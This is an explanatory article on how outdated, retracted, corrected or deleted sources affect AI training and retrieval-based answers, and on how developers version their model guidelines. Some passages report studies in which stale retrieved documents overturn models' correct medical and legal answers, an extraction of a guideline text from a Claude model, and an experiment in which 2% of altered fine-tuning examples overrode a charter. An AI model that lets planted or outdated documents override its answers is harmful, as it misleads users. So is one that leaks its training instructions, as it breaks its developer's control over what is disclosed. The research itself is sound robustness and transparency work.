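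Waiting for the next model is often sensible for a minor correction, because retraining for one changed verb would be a waste and every intervention can have side effects. If an error could injure someone, the developer shouldn't wait. Waiting works only if the developer also fixes the data, since old copies will still be on other sites and the next crawl may collect them again. The developer needs a list of replaced and removed texts to apply to each new dataset, and needs to search for near-duplicates as well as exact copies.

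### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase personal data about them in some cases, for example if the organisation no longer needs the data, or if the person objects to its use and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and information and for some archiving and research.

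The right belongs to individuals, so Google could not use it to remove its weapons pledge from a dataset. It also does not depend on whether the original page is still online. The nurse could make a request before deleting her post, and deleting the post does not count as a request. If a text contains a false statement about her, she can ask for a correction under Article 16 instead.

A deletion request can cover the captured page, the extracted text, the training set, any search index and the provenance record, which may contain the nurse's name and the address of her post. Good versioning makes these copies easier to find, but a policy of keeping every version makes it harder to justify keeping them. The developer should delete the text and keep only what it needs to show that it complied and to block the post from later crawls. A digest of the text can help block exact copies. However,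 someone could guess a short text and confirm the guess by computing its digest, so the developer should compute the digest with a secret key.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, which would limit erasure to the datasets and the system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It said regulators have to consider how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, regulators can order it to delete the data or, where proportionate, the model.

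The Board's approach fits the evidence on memorisation better, since models can reproduce some passages and not others. Under this approach, a developer should test whether its model outputs the nurse's health history when someone asks about her. If it does, an output filter can quickly stop most disclosures, though the information stays in the parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filter, so for these models, carefully removing personal data before training is much more valuable than any later remedy.

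### Choosing a response

The table combines these policies into a default for each kind of change. No one has compared the options in a training experiment, so the defaults are based on judgement.

| What happened | Next training run | Stored record | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher corrected an error | Use the corrected text | Keep both versions and link them | Test for the error; act quickly if it could cause harm |
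| A journal retracted a paper | Leave it out if its results are unreliable; otherwise attach the notice | Keep the notice and its reason | Supply the notice when the paper comes up |
| An institution announced a new policy | Use mainly the current text; add dated older versions if the history matters | Keep every version | Supply the current text; train further if post-training taught the old rule |
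| An important source changed without notice | Use the last accepted version until the publisher confirms the change | Keep both, with capture times | Leave it alone until the change is confirmed |
| An institution deleted a public commitment | Include it only as a dated, withdrawn statement | Keep the text and evidence of the deletion | Check that it doesn't present the commitment as current |
| A private person deleted a personal post | Leave it out | Delete the text; keep only what is needed to block it | Filter answers that reveal it |
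| A person made a valid erasure request | Remove every copy and block later ones | Keep only proof of compliance and a means of blocking | Test for disclosure; filter, then unlearn or retrain if needed |
| A source of little importance keeps changing and no one can verify it | Exclude it | Keep the address and the reason | Do nothing unless tests find a problem |

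## Answering questions from sources that have changed

A search for the current text can also return an old copy, and the model then has to work out which version applies. Experiments from 2026 show that models often fail at this, sometimes on questions they would have answered correctly without any document.

### When an old document overturns a right answer

Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the patient's heart still pumped normally, but guidelines have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms.

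They first asked 12 models medical questions without giving them any documents. The models scored 88% to 100% on reversals that were already years old when the models came out, but only 61% to 90% on the 87 recent ones.

The team then showed models one outdated document per question and counted how often it changed an answer the model had got right without it. Across four open models, outdated documents changed 66% to 91% of correct answers in medicine, 41% to 54% in platform policy, 20% to 62% in law and 17% to 35% in software. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly on its own, but outdated documents still changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When the team gave six open models the current medical document instead, each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. The models used documents well but didn't reliably check whether a document still applied.

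The rates for the four open models come from a prompt that called the old document "most current" and told the model to follow it over its prior knowledge, so they partly measure instruction-following. When the prompt gave only the document's year and no such instruction, the document still overturned 30% of correct medical answers from the smaller Llama model and 37% from the smaller Qwen model. This second test is closer to ordinary use, although each document was a single recommendation without the surrounding text that might reveal its age.

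### Measuring whether a model notices that guidance has lapsed

A model could resist old documents simply by ignoring all documents. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a known end date and asked each question twice, once for a date when the old guidance was valid and once for a date after it had lapsed. The document, question and answer options stayed the same. Their measure, the applicability gap, is

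G = R(valid) − R(lapsed)

where R is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. Suppose a model gives the old answer to 48 of the 50 questions while the guidance is valid, and to 41 after it lapses. Its gap is 0.96 − 0.82 = 0.14. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always follows the document scores 0, and so does one that always ignores it.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
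|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can use an end date but don't reliably infer one from ordinary dates. That is fair, but a dates-only prompt with a 2015 guideline and a question about 2024 doesn't show whether anyone replaced the guideline in between. Once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The larger models did this almost perfectly, much as they chose corrected legal text in Gracia's test when the prompt labelled it. All four models in the table date from 2024, so newer ones may do better with dates alone.

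A model may follow a document even if it can label it as outdated. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. In a separate test, where it was instructed to follow the document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without one. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its labels are poor evidence that it could tell outdated documents from current ones.

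A search system can try to remove old documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by a score that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, with a small bonus for wording about one document replacing another. When the dates were accurate, the ranking reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. When the dates were wrong, the system never chose the current document. A preference for recent documents also fails whenever someone asks about the past.

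### Finding the version in force on a given date

Questions about the past are common in customs law, where an importer may need the duty rate for a shipment that arrived three years ago. *Time Present and Time Past* has 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Nine models answered the questions from memory, then with passages from a search, and finally with the full documents needed to answer them. The table gives the best score any model achieved.

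| Task | Memory | Search | Right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named document | 41.8% | 94.1% | 88.0% |
| Find the value in force on a given date | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Work out the date first ("three years later"), then find the value | 12.4% | 48.0% | 68.0% |
| Answer correctly after a preamble that states a wrong version | 7.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 35.4% | 58.1% | 68.5% |

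Reading one document was much easier for the models than choosing between versions. Choosing was hard partly because the search matched passages by meaning and ignored their dates, so it could return the notice that set a rate and miss the one that changed it. In 17% of cases, a model answered correctly with the full documents but not with the search results.

Models still got 29% of answers wrong when given the right documents, so better search alone would not fix every error. Some answers gave the right rule with the wrong date. In 5.5% of cases, a model answered correctly from memory but changed to a wrong answer when given the document. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly recalled that one set of rules took effect on 5 June 2016, then misread a date in the Bangla calendar and changed its answer to 2 June.

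Models also seemed to order figures as if they only go up. Bangladesh raised the baggage allowance for airline crew from $100 to $300, then cut it to $150 in 2025. Asked to put the three amounts in date order from memory, all nine models answered $100, $150, $300. When given the documents, eight of the nine got the order right.

In the preamble task, models without documents repeated the false version 65% of the time. With the right documents, they repeated it 16% of the time and gave the official value 66% of the time. These results are less bleak than the benchmark creators' conclusion that models trust a confident false statement over the official text. The task has the lowest scores in the table, probably because of strict marking, since an answer with the right value and a wrong date could get no credit. The benchmark covers only one country's customs rules, in a difficult mix of Bangla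 and English, so its percentages may not apply to company policies.

### Whether models know that a paper was retracted

A journal that retracts a paper withdraws all of it, so a model doesn't have to choose between two wordings. Models still do badly at recognising retractions. Thelwall made the test easy by choosing 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of attention online, but the three open models denied more than 80% of the retractions. GPT OSS 120B identified 29, Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19.

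Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, its explanation was usually partly or entirely wrong. Gemma attributed a journal's retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper to fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, and others had questioned the reliability of some data. The notice contains no allegation of fabrication.

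The models may have been able to identify more retractions than they reported. The prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text did not mention a retraction. They also could not search the web for a retraction notice, as a chatbot could. False claims of retraction were rare, at about 0.1% of usable answers when the models read full papers that no journal had retracted. A label in the text was far more reliable than the models' memory. The benchmark accidentally included three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED", and the models reported those retractions in eight of nine answers.

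### Factual guidance is different from a model's values

These studies measure how models handle factual guidance, such as which drug to recommend, which duty applies or whether a journal withdrew a paper. None measures a model's values, so their percentages are not estimates of how easily an old document could change those values.

When medical guidance changes, a model should usually give the new recommendation as its answer, but when a company changes its principles, the model should report the change without adopting either version as its own. If a search returns an old copy of the guidelines that the model's developer wrote, the model can likewise describe the copy and its date, but text from a web page shouldn't change how it behaves.

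### A procedure for answering

The evidence suggests four steps, though no one has tested them together:

1. Identify the date the question is about. If the user gives none, assume they mean today.
2. Name the version that applied on that date, and say when it took effect.
3. Say whether a later version exists, and when the list of versions was last updated.
4. Separate "the publisher said this then" from "the publisher holds this now".

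A model should first check which date a question concerns, because the right source may be a superseded text. Suppose a patient asks in December whether hospital staff should have asked her before sharing her record on 20 February 2026. The hospital changed *must* to *should* in its policy on 2 March, so the old wording applies. A model that always used the newest page would overstate how much freedom the staff had.

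The second step requires more than the date of the page that mentions the rule. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) describes a June 2024 legal answer about primary teachers' summer holidays that cites Article 111 of the Labour Code. That article covers weekly breaks in the 2019 code, but the answer quotes the repealed 2012 code, as do 115 others whose dates point to the 2019 version. When a model answers from memory, its effective cutoff creates the same risk of using the wrong version.

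For the third step, a record that lists no later version is weak evidence that none exists. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards that had been replaced. Given summaries of the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. It caught only one when also given a record that lacked the entries for the replacements and so still listed the old standards as in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. When warned that the record might be incomplete, these three models caught most of the citations it had caused them to miss, but some false alarms also returned. A model should therefore read the documents as well as the record, and "no later version as of 2 December" is safer to say than "this is the current version".

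The model can answer a short question from the current version of a source without describing earlier ones. If a patient asks what the hospital's rule is, for example, the current rule and its date are enough. The model should mention the older version if the user seems to be relying on it or asks what changed.

### A company's dropped commitment

Suppose someone asks in December 2026, "Has Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fall behind?" The promise was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The answer depends on the date:

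| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Version 1.0 required a temporary pause in training if safety measures fell behind |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional commitment and promised delays only in certain situations |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause when it sees fit |
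| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 took effect |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models |

"Has promised" could refer to the past or the present, so the answer should cover both. For the past, PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause.

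Headlines about the change can mislead in both directions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge. That is true of the unconditional pledge, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the text of version 3.0, still promises to delay development as needed if Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

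The November news could mislead a model into saying that Anthropic had restored the old promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in general release, but a current pause doesn't by itself bind the company to pause in future.

The model also has to find the latest version. A copy of Anthropic's policy page last updated on 26 May 2026 lists version 3.3 as the newest. That was right until 8 July, and nothing in the copy could warn a later reader. The page as Anthropic updated it on 2 December lists version 3.4, with a marked-up comparison to show what changed. The list alone doesn't reveal whether the two conditional promises survived, so the model should open version 3.4 before describing them as current. If it can't, it could answer:

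> Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that with promises to delay development only in certain situations. I haven't been able to check whether version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, still includes those promises. Anthropic also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, but that is a separate decision.

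### Reporting a deleted statement

Anthropic keeps its old versions online, but many publishers don't. Reporting a deleted statement helps keep the public record accurate when an institution made a promise to the public and people may have relied on it. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) did this fairly by describing the missing passage, saying how they knew of it and asking Google for comment. A model can do the same by giving the old wording, the evidence for it and any explanation from the publisher.

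The nurse who deleted her post about depression is a different case, because she could lose a job if a chatbot repeated the post to an employer who asked about her, and the public doesn't need to know what it said. The chatbot shouldn't hint at the post either, because even "she deleted a post about her health" reveals too much. It can still discuss her argument for human support without connecting it to her.

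A false report of a retraction can also hurt people. One of Thelwall's models made up a detailed retraction notice for a paper that no journal had retracted, including a claim that its authors had copied text, equations and figures. A model should report a retraction only when it can cite a notice, and should take the reason from that notice.

Publishers sometimes remove a page or statement because they have done what it promised, so a removal alone doesn't show that they disowned it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build an internal method for finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards. Anthropic took the goal off its live roadmap on 19 October 2026, 13 days after completing it. A model that compared only the versions of the roadmap from before and after that date could wrongly report that Anthropic had abandoned the goal. If the publisher has posted no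 notice explaining a removal, the model should say that the statement no longer appears at that address, give the date of the last known copy, and avoid guessing why it was removed.

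## Publishing versions of model guidelines and training sources

A model can report what a company used to promise only if someone kept the old wording. The same is true of the guidelines developers publish for their models' behavior, which are also web pages. Anthropic and OpenAI have dedicated theirs to the public domain, so old copies can keep circulating on other sites. A later model can then learn rules that its developer has dropped, or describe a competitor's old rules as current. How easily people can identify an outdated copy depends on what the developer publishes about its versions.

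### OpenAI's dated releases

OpenAI gives releases of the Model Spec their own pages, with the date in the address. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links to the newest release at its dated address. The October 2025 release also has its date at the top of the text (OpenAI, 2025). The site's front page leads to the latest release, so citing only the front page doesn't identify a version.

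There have been at least eight releases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes those from September 2025 to August 2026, and Releasebot's copy of the notes, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, adds the one from October 2026.

| Release | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | First draft |
| 12 February 2025 | Major update; public-domain licence |
| 11 April 2025 | Interim revision |
| 12 September 2025 | Top level of authority renamed from "Platform" to "Root" and placed above "System"; principles for agents |
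| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | Guidance on false premises, relationships with teenagers and the model's own limits |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; most style guidance dropped; "GPT" replaces "the assistant" |

These changes can help date a stray copy. A copy that uses "Platform" for the top level of authority is from before September 2025, and one that uses "GPT" for the model throughout is from October 2026 or later.

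OpenAI also keeps an archive of past releases in a public GitHub repository. In a copy of the repository's front page from October 2025, OpenAI describes the archive as "starting from the second release on 2025-02-12". Unless OpenAI has since added the first draft, which it announced in *Introducing the Model Spec*, readers have to find that draft elsewhere. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the second release, warned that not every later update would get a blog post, so the archive and the changelog are more important.

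Dated releases let outsiders check OpenAI's account of a change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a comparison of the October 2026 text with the previous version. OpenAI wrote in its release note that it had retired most detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz found that this included the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious", though some of their content survives, and objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI also mentioned in the note that it had revised guidance on the side effects of a model's actions, but only the changelog specifies that this guidance moved from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz still judged the two texts similar overall, which nobody could have established from the release note.

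The date on a changelog entry doesn't prove when readers could first see it. Releasebot records when it first detects each entry. It detected another OpenAI note dated 29 October 2026 that day, but didn't detect the Model Spec note with the same date until 6 November, so OpenAI probably added the Model Spec note late. The delay did no harm, because the new Spec was public by 29 October, when Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported it.

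OpenAI also controls the archive, so it could edit a dated page or rewrite the repository's history. A timestamped digest of each release, along with copies saved in independent archives, would make such changes detectable.

### Anthropic's single current text

In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic promised only to maintain "an up-to-date version of Claude's constitution on our website". It can keep that promise by overwriting the old text with each update.

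Some earlier texts are still available. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude on 9 May 2023, and in 2024, with Claude 3, it disclosed that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights. The 2023 page was still online in March 2026, under a notice that dated the new version and linked to it. The January 2026 text is available as a PDF with the month at the foot of the page, and as an e-book in which Askell and colleagues give the publication date as 21 January.

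The live page is harder to date. In a copy from 29 November 2026, Askell and colleagues' constitution begins without a version date or a link to earlier versions. At least one word seems to have changed since the start of the year. In early 2026, Mowshowitz quoted the preface in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* with the phrase "all our other guidance and training", while the November copy has "all of our other guidance and training". The difference doesn't affect the meaning, and a slip in the quotation could explain it. Comparing the full January PDF with the live page would show whether Anthropic has changed anything more important, but readers shouldn't have to do that to find out whether there is a new version.

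The announcement's modification date doesn't settle the question either. The page's code gives a publication date of 22 January 2026 and a modification date of 14 October 2026, with no note of what changed. As with Last-Modified headers, a new page template can update the modification date, and an edit to the constitution, which is on a separate page, may leave it unchanged. The publication date is also a day later than the one in the e-book, perhaps because of time zones.

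Anthropic already keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online and provides a marked-up comparison for the latest one. The same arrangement would work for the constitution, where it may matter more than it does for OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as written mainly for people and as "an interface, not an implementation". Anthropic, by contrast, writes the constitution primarily for Claude and generates training examples from it, so an unrecorded edit can spread through a large amount of training data.

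Other large developers publish less of this kind of material. Since May 2025, xAI has posted the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in a public repository, where readers can see each edit. But a system prompt is an instruction given to the model at the start of a conversation, and it may differ from the guidelines used in its training. Google has published policy guidelines for its Gemini app, but they are a short set of content rules rather than a full account of how the model should behave.

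### Which version trained which model

A complete archive still wouldn't show which version a particular model learned from. Neither OpenAI's account of its approach nor Anthropic's announcement names a version for any model, and outsiders can't reliably infer the version from release dates.

Willison recounts that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a text that it published only later. Readers on the forum LessWrong noted that the published constitution is more than twice as long as the text Richard Weiss had extracted from the model. The extraction may have been incomplete, but a difference this large suggests that Anthropic expanded the document before publishing it. If so, the exact text used to train Opus 4.5 may never have been public.

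OpenAI's models can instead lag behind the published text. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may not have caught up. When it released the October 2026 version, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks later. The dates are consistent with training the model towards the October text, the August text or a mixture of the two.

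Readers also can't use dates to tell which text a model was trained towards, even when the public text stays the same. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, among others, between the December 2025 and August 2026 releases of its guidelines. The company could have trained both towards the December text, or trained the later one towards an internal draft of the August text.

Without this information, it is also hard to tell how much of a model's apparent progress is real. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. An AI grader read the Spec, the conversation and a short scoring guide, then scored the answer from 1 to 7. It did this five times for each answer, which passed if the median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

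Guo and Wolfe expected some of this increase because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own answers, although the researchers had checked the scoring guides against human judgements.

To separate progress from changes in the rules, let C(m, v) be the share of prompts on which model m complies with version v. Then

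C(new, current) − C(old, current) = [C(new, current) − C(old, original)] + [C(old, original) − C(old, current)]

Here "original" means the version of the Spec that OpenAI used to train the old model. The second bracket is the part of the gap that comes from judging the old model by later rules. If GPT-4o scored 77% against its original version, for example, 5 of the 17 points between it and GPT-5 Thinking would come from changes to the Spec, leaving 12. Anyone could run this test for the releases in the public archive after adapting the prompts and scoring guides to each version, but OpenAI would first have to name the original version for each model.

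A stated version would also help outsiders interpret a failure. If a model doesn't follow the principles for users under 18, it is following older rules if OpenAI trained it towards the October 2025 release, whereas the training failed if the target was the December release. Outsiders could also check that the version existed before training finished, and test the model on rules that differ between versions.

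The model's behavior was not enough to confirm that the developer had used that version of the document, because a model can behave as a document requires without having been trained on it. Only someone with access to the training records could confirm it.

A version number also doesn't identify everything that shapes a model. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, but the company has specialised models that don't fully fit it. Claude receives more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't present the Spec as a complete account of its internal policies.

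In a comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an analysis of the February 2025 release, a reader argues that publishing a full specification is of little use without a commitment to keep doing so, because the company could later keep the real one secret without breaking a promise. The reader also asks what rules apply to models that a company uses only internally. The objection is fair, and a signed statement for each model would partly meet it, because a company that used different rules would have to publish a false statement instead of staying silent, as it can now.

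### What disclosure laws require

Guideline documents are a tiny share of what a model reads. For the rest of the training data, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require developers to publish a summary:

| | EU AI Act, Article 53 | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians |
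| Sources | Large public datasets by name; the main domains in the provider's own crawls | The sources or owners of the datasets |
| Dates | The months in which crawling began and ended; the latest date of data collection | The period of collection; when the developer first used the datasets |
| Individual pages, captures or digests | Not required | Not required |
| Status | Applies to new models since 2 August 2025 and to older ones from 2 August 2027 | Applies since 1 January 2026 |

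The European Commission published a template for the EU summary in July 2025, and has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A provider that crawls the web itself has to name its crawlers and describe how they behave, including whether they follow robots.txt. It must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers don't have to list the addresses of individual pages, partly to protect trade secrets.

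AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary", including whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material and how the developer cleaned them. The law lets developers decide how much detail to give. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

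A summary can comply with both laws without identifying any version of a source. Suppose a developer reports that it crawled the web from January to March 2026 and lists the hospital's domain. The hospital changed *must* to *should* on 2 March, so the dataset could contain the old wording, the new wording, both or neither.

Common Crawl is a partial exception. If a developer names the exact monthly archives it used, anyone can search their indexes for the hospital's page and read the captures. They still can't tell whether the developer's filters removed the page, or which wording remained after deduplication. If the crawl is private, they can't see the captures either.

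Both laws are more useful for finding out whether a developer used a source than for finding out which wording the model was trained on. A publisher that sees its domain in a summary can object or ask for more information, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to learn the wording.

### Committing to a dataset without releasing it

A developer may have good reasons to keep its dataset private, including copyright, personal data and competition. It can still publish something now that will let it prove later what the dataset contained. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It works as follows:

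1. For each document in the final training set, the developer writes a record with the exact text, the address, the capture time and the number of times the model will see it.
2. It adds a long random number to each record and computes a digest of the two together.
3. It combines the digests in pairs, as in a public append-only log, until a single digest covers the whole dataset.
4. It publishes this final digest with a trusted timestamp, and stores the records and random numbers privately.

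If the hospital later asks which wording of its policy was in the data, the developer shows it the record, the record's random number and the other digests needed to recompute the final digest. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, with 3.15 billion sampled documents, that takes 32 digests, or about one kilobyte. If the result matches the published digest, the record was in the committed dataset, because the developer can't invent a matching record afterwards.

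The random numbers protect the other documents. One of the 32 digests belongs to a neighbouring record, and its random number prevents the hospital from confirming a guess at that record's text. If the developer later has to erase someone's post, it can destroy the random number along with the text, which makes the remaining digest practically useless for testing guesses.

Computing the digests takes little processing time. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens come to roughly 24 terabytes of text, at four bytes per token. A processor core that computes digests at one gigabyte per second would need less than seven hours to process all of it. Keeping the records is more work, especially if the pipeline discards addresses and dates.

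Proving that a text was absent is much harder. The hospital may want to know that the dataset did not also contain the version with *should*. In principle, the developer can give every possible text a fixed place in the structure and show that the place for this text is empty. But random numbers hide where a text belongs, so the developer would need a more complex tool, such as a verifiable random function, which computes a secret position and produces a proof that it is correct. Even then, the proof covers only one exact text. A copy with a different comma would have a different place, so the proof doesn't rule out a near-duplicate of the policy.

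A commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on the committed dataset, since a dishonest company could commit to a harmless dataset and train on another. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer also save copies of the model during training. An inspector could then repeat selected parts of the training with the committed data and check that the results closely match the saved copies. The inspector needs the data, the code and suitable hardware, so this is a task for a trusted auditor. Researchers have built cryptographic proofs of training that keep the data secret, but these need far too much computation for the largest models.

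The developer also has to make the commitment before a dispute begins, and can still refuse to open it. A regulator or a contract could require the developer to answer certain requests, such as those from publishers about their own pages. Even without such a requirement, a published digest would discourage the developer from altering its records after a complaint, because the altered records would no longer match the digest.

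### A minimum public record

Publishing a short record for each model would give outsiders most of the information they currently lack. The record below is a proposal. The developer, model and entries are invented, and the digests are shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-4, released 1 December 2026 |
| Guideline document | Version 2.1, 14 September 2026, at a permanent address; SHA-256 digest 7c3e…a915 |
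| Use in training | Midtraining documents and 97% of post-training examples based on guidelines |
| Older guideline text still in use | The other 3% of those examples, generated from version 2.0 |
| Changes since version 2.0 | Rule 14, on sharing personal records: *must* ask became *should* ask; full comparison published |
| Unpublished guidelines | Two, on cybersecurity and medical advice; a commitment to each text |
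| Outside texts adapted | One platform's terms of service, captured 3 August 2026; digest e08b…42d6 |
| Web data | Common Crawl's monthly archives from January to August 2026; own crawl, 1 March to 31 July 2026 |
| Choice between versions of a page | The latest capture from the publisher's own address, where one exists |
| Dataset commitment | 91fa…0c7b, timestamped 20 September 2026 |
| Questions from publishers | A contact address; the developer reports which wordings of the publisher's own pages it holds |
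| History of this record | Second version, 9 December 2026; corrects the end date of the developer's crawl |

The row on older guideline text is included because changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples was enough to override a charter in Baines and colleagues' experiment with the invented dispatcher. If Example-4 keeps telling hospital staff that they *must* ask, the 3% of old examples would be an obvious place to look for the cause.

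The record doesn't list individual web pages, so it wouldn't draw attention to a personal post that its author had deleted. It also doesn't reveal how the developer filters or mixes its data, the information companies are likely to guard most closely. The rows on guidelines need no new technology. OpenAI already publishes dated versions of its Spec and would only have to name one for each model. Anthropic would first have to give each version of the constitution a permanent address.
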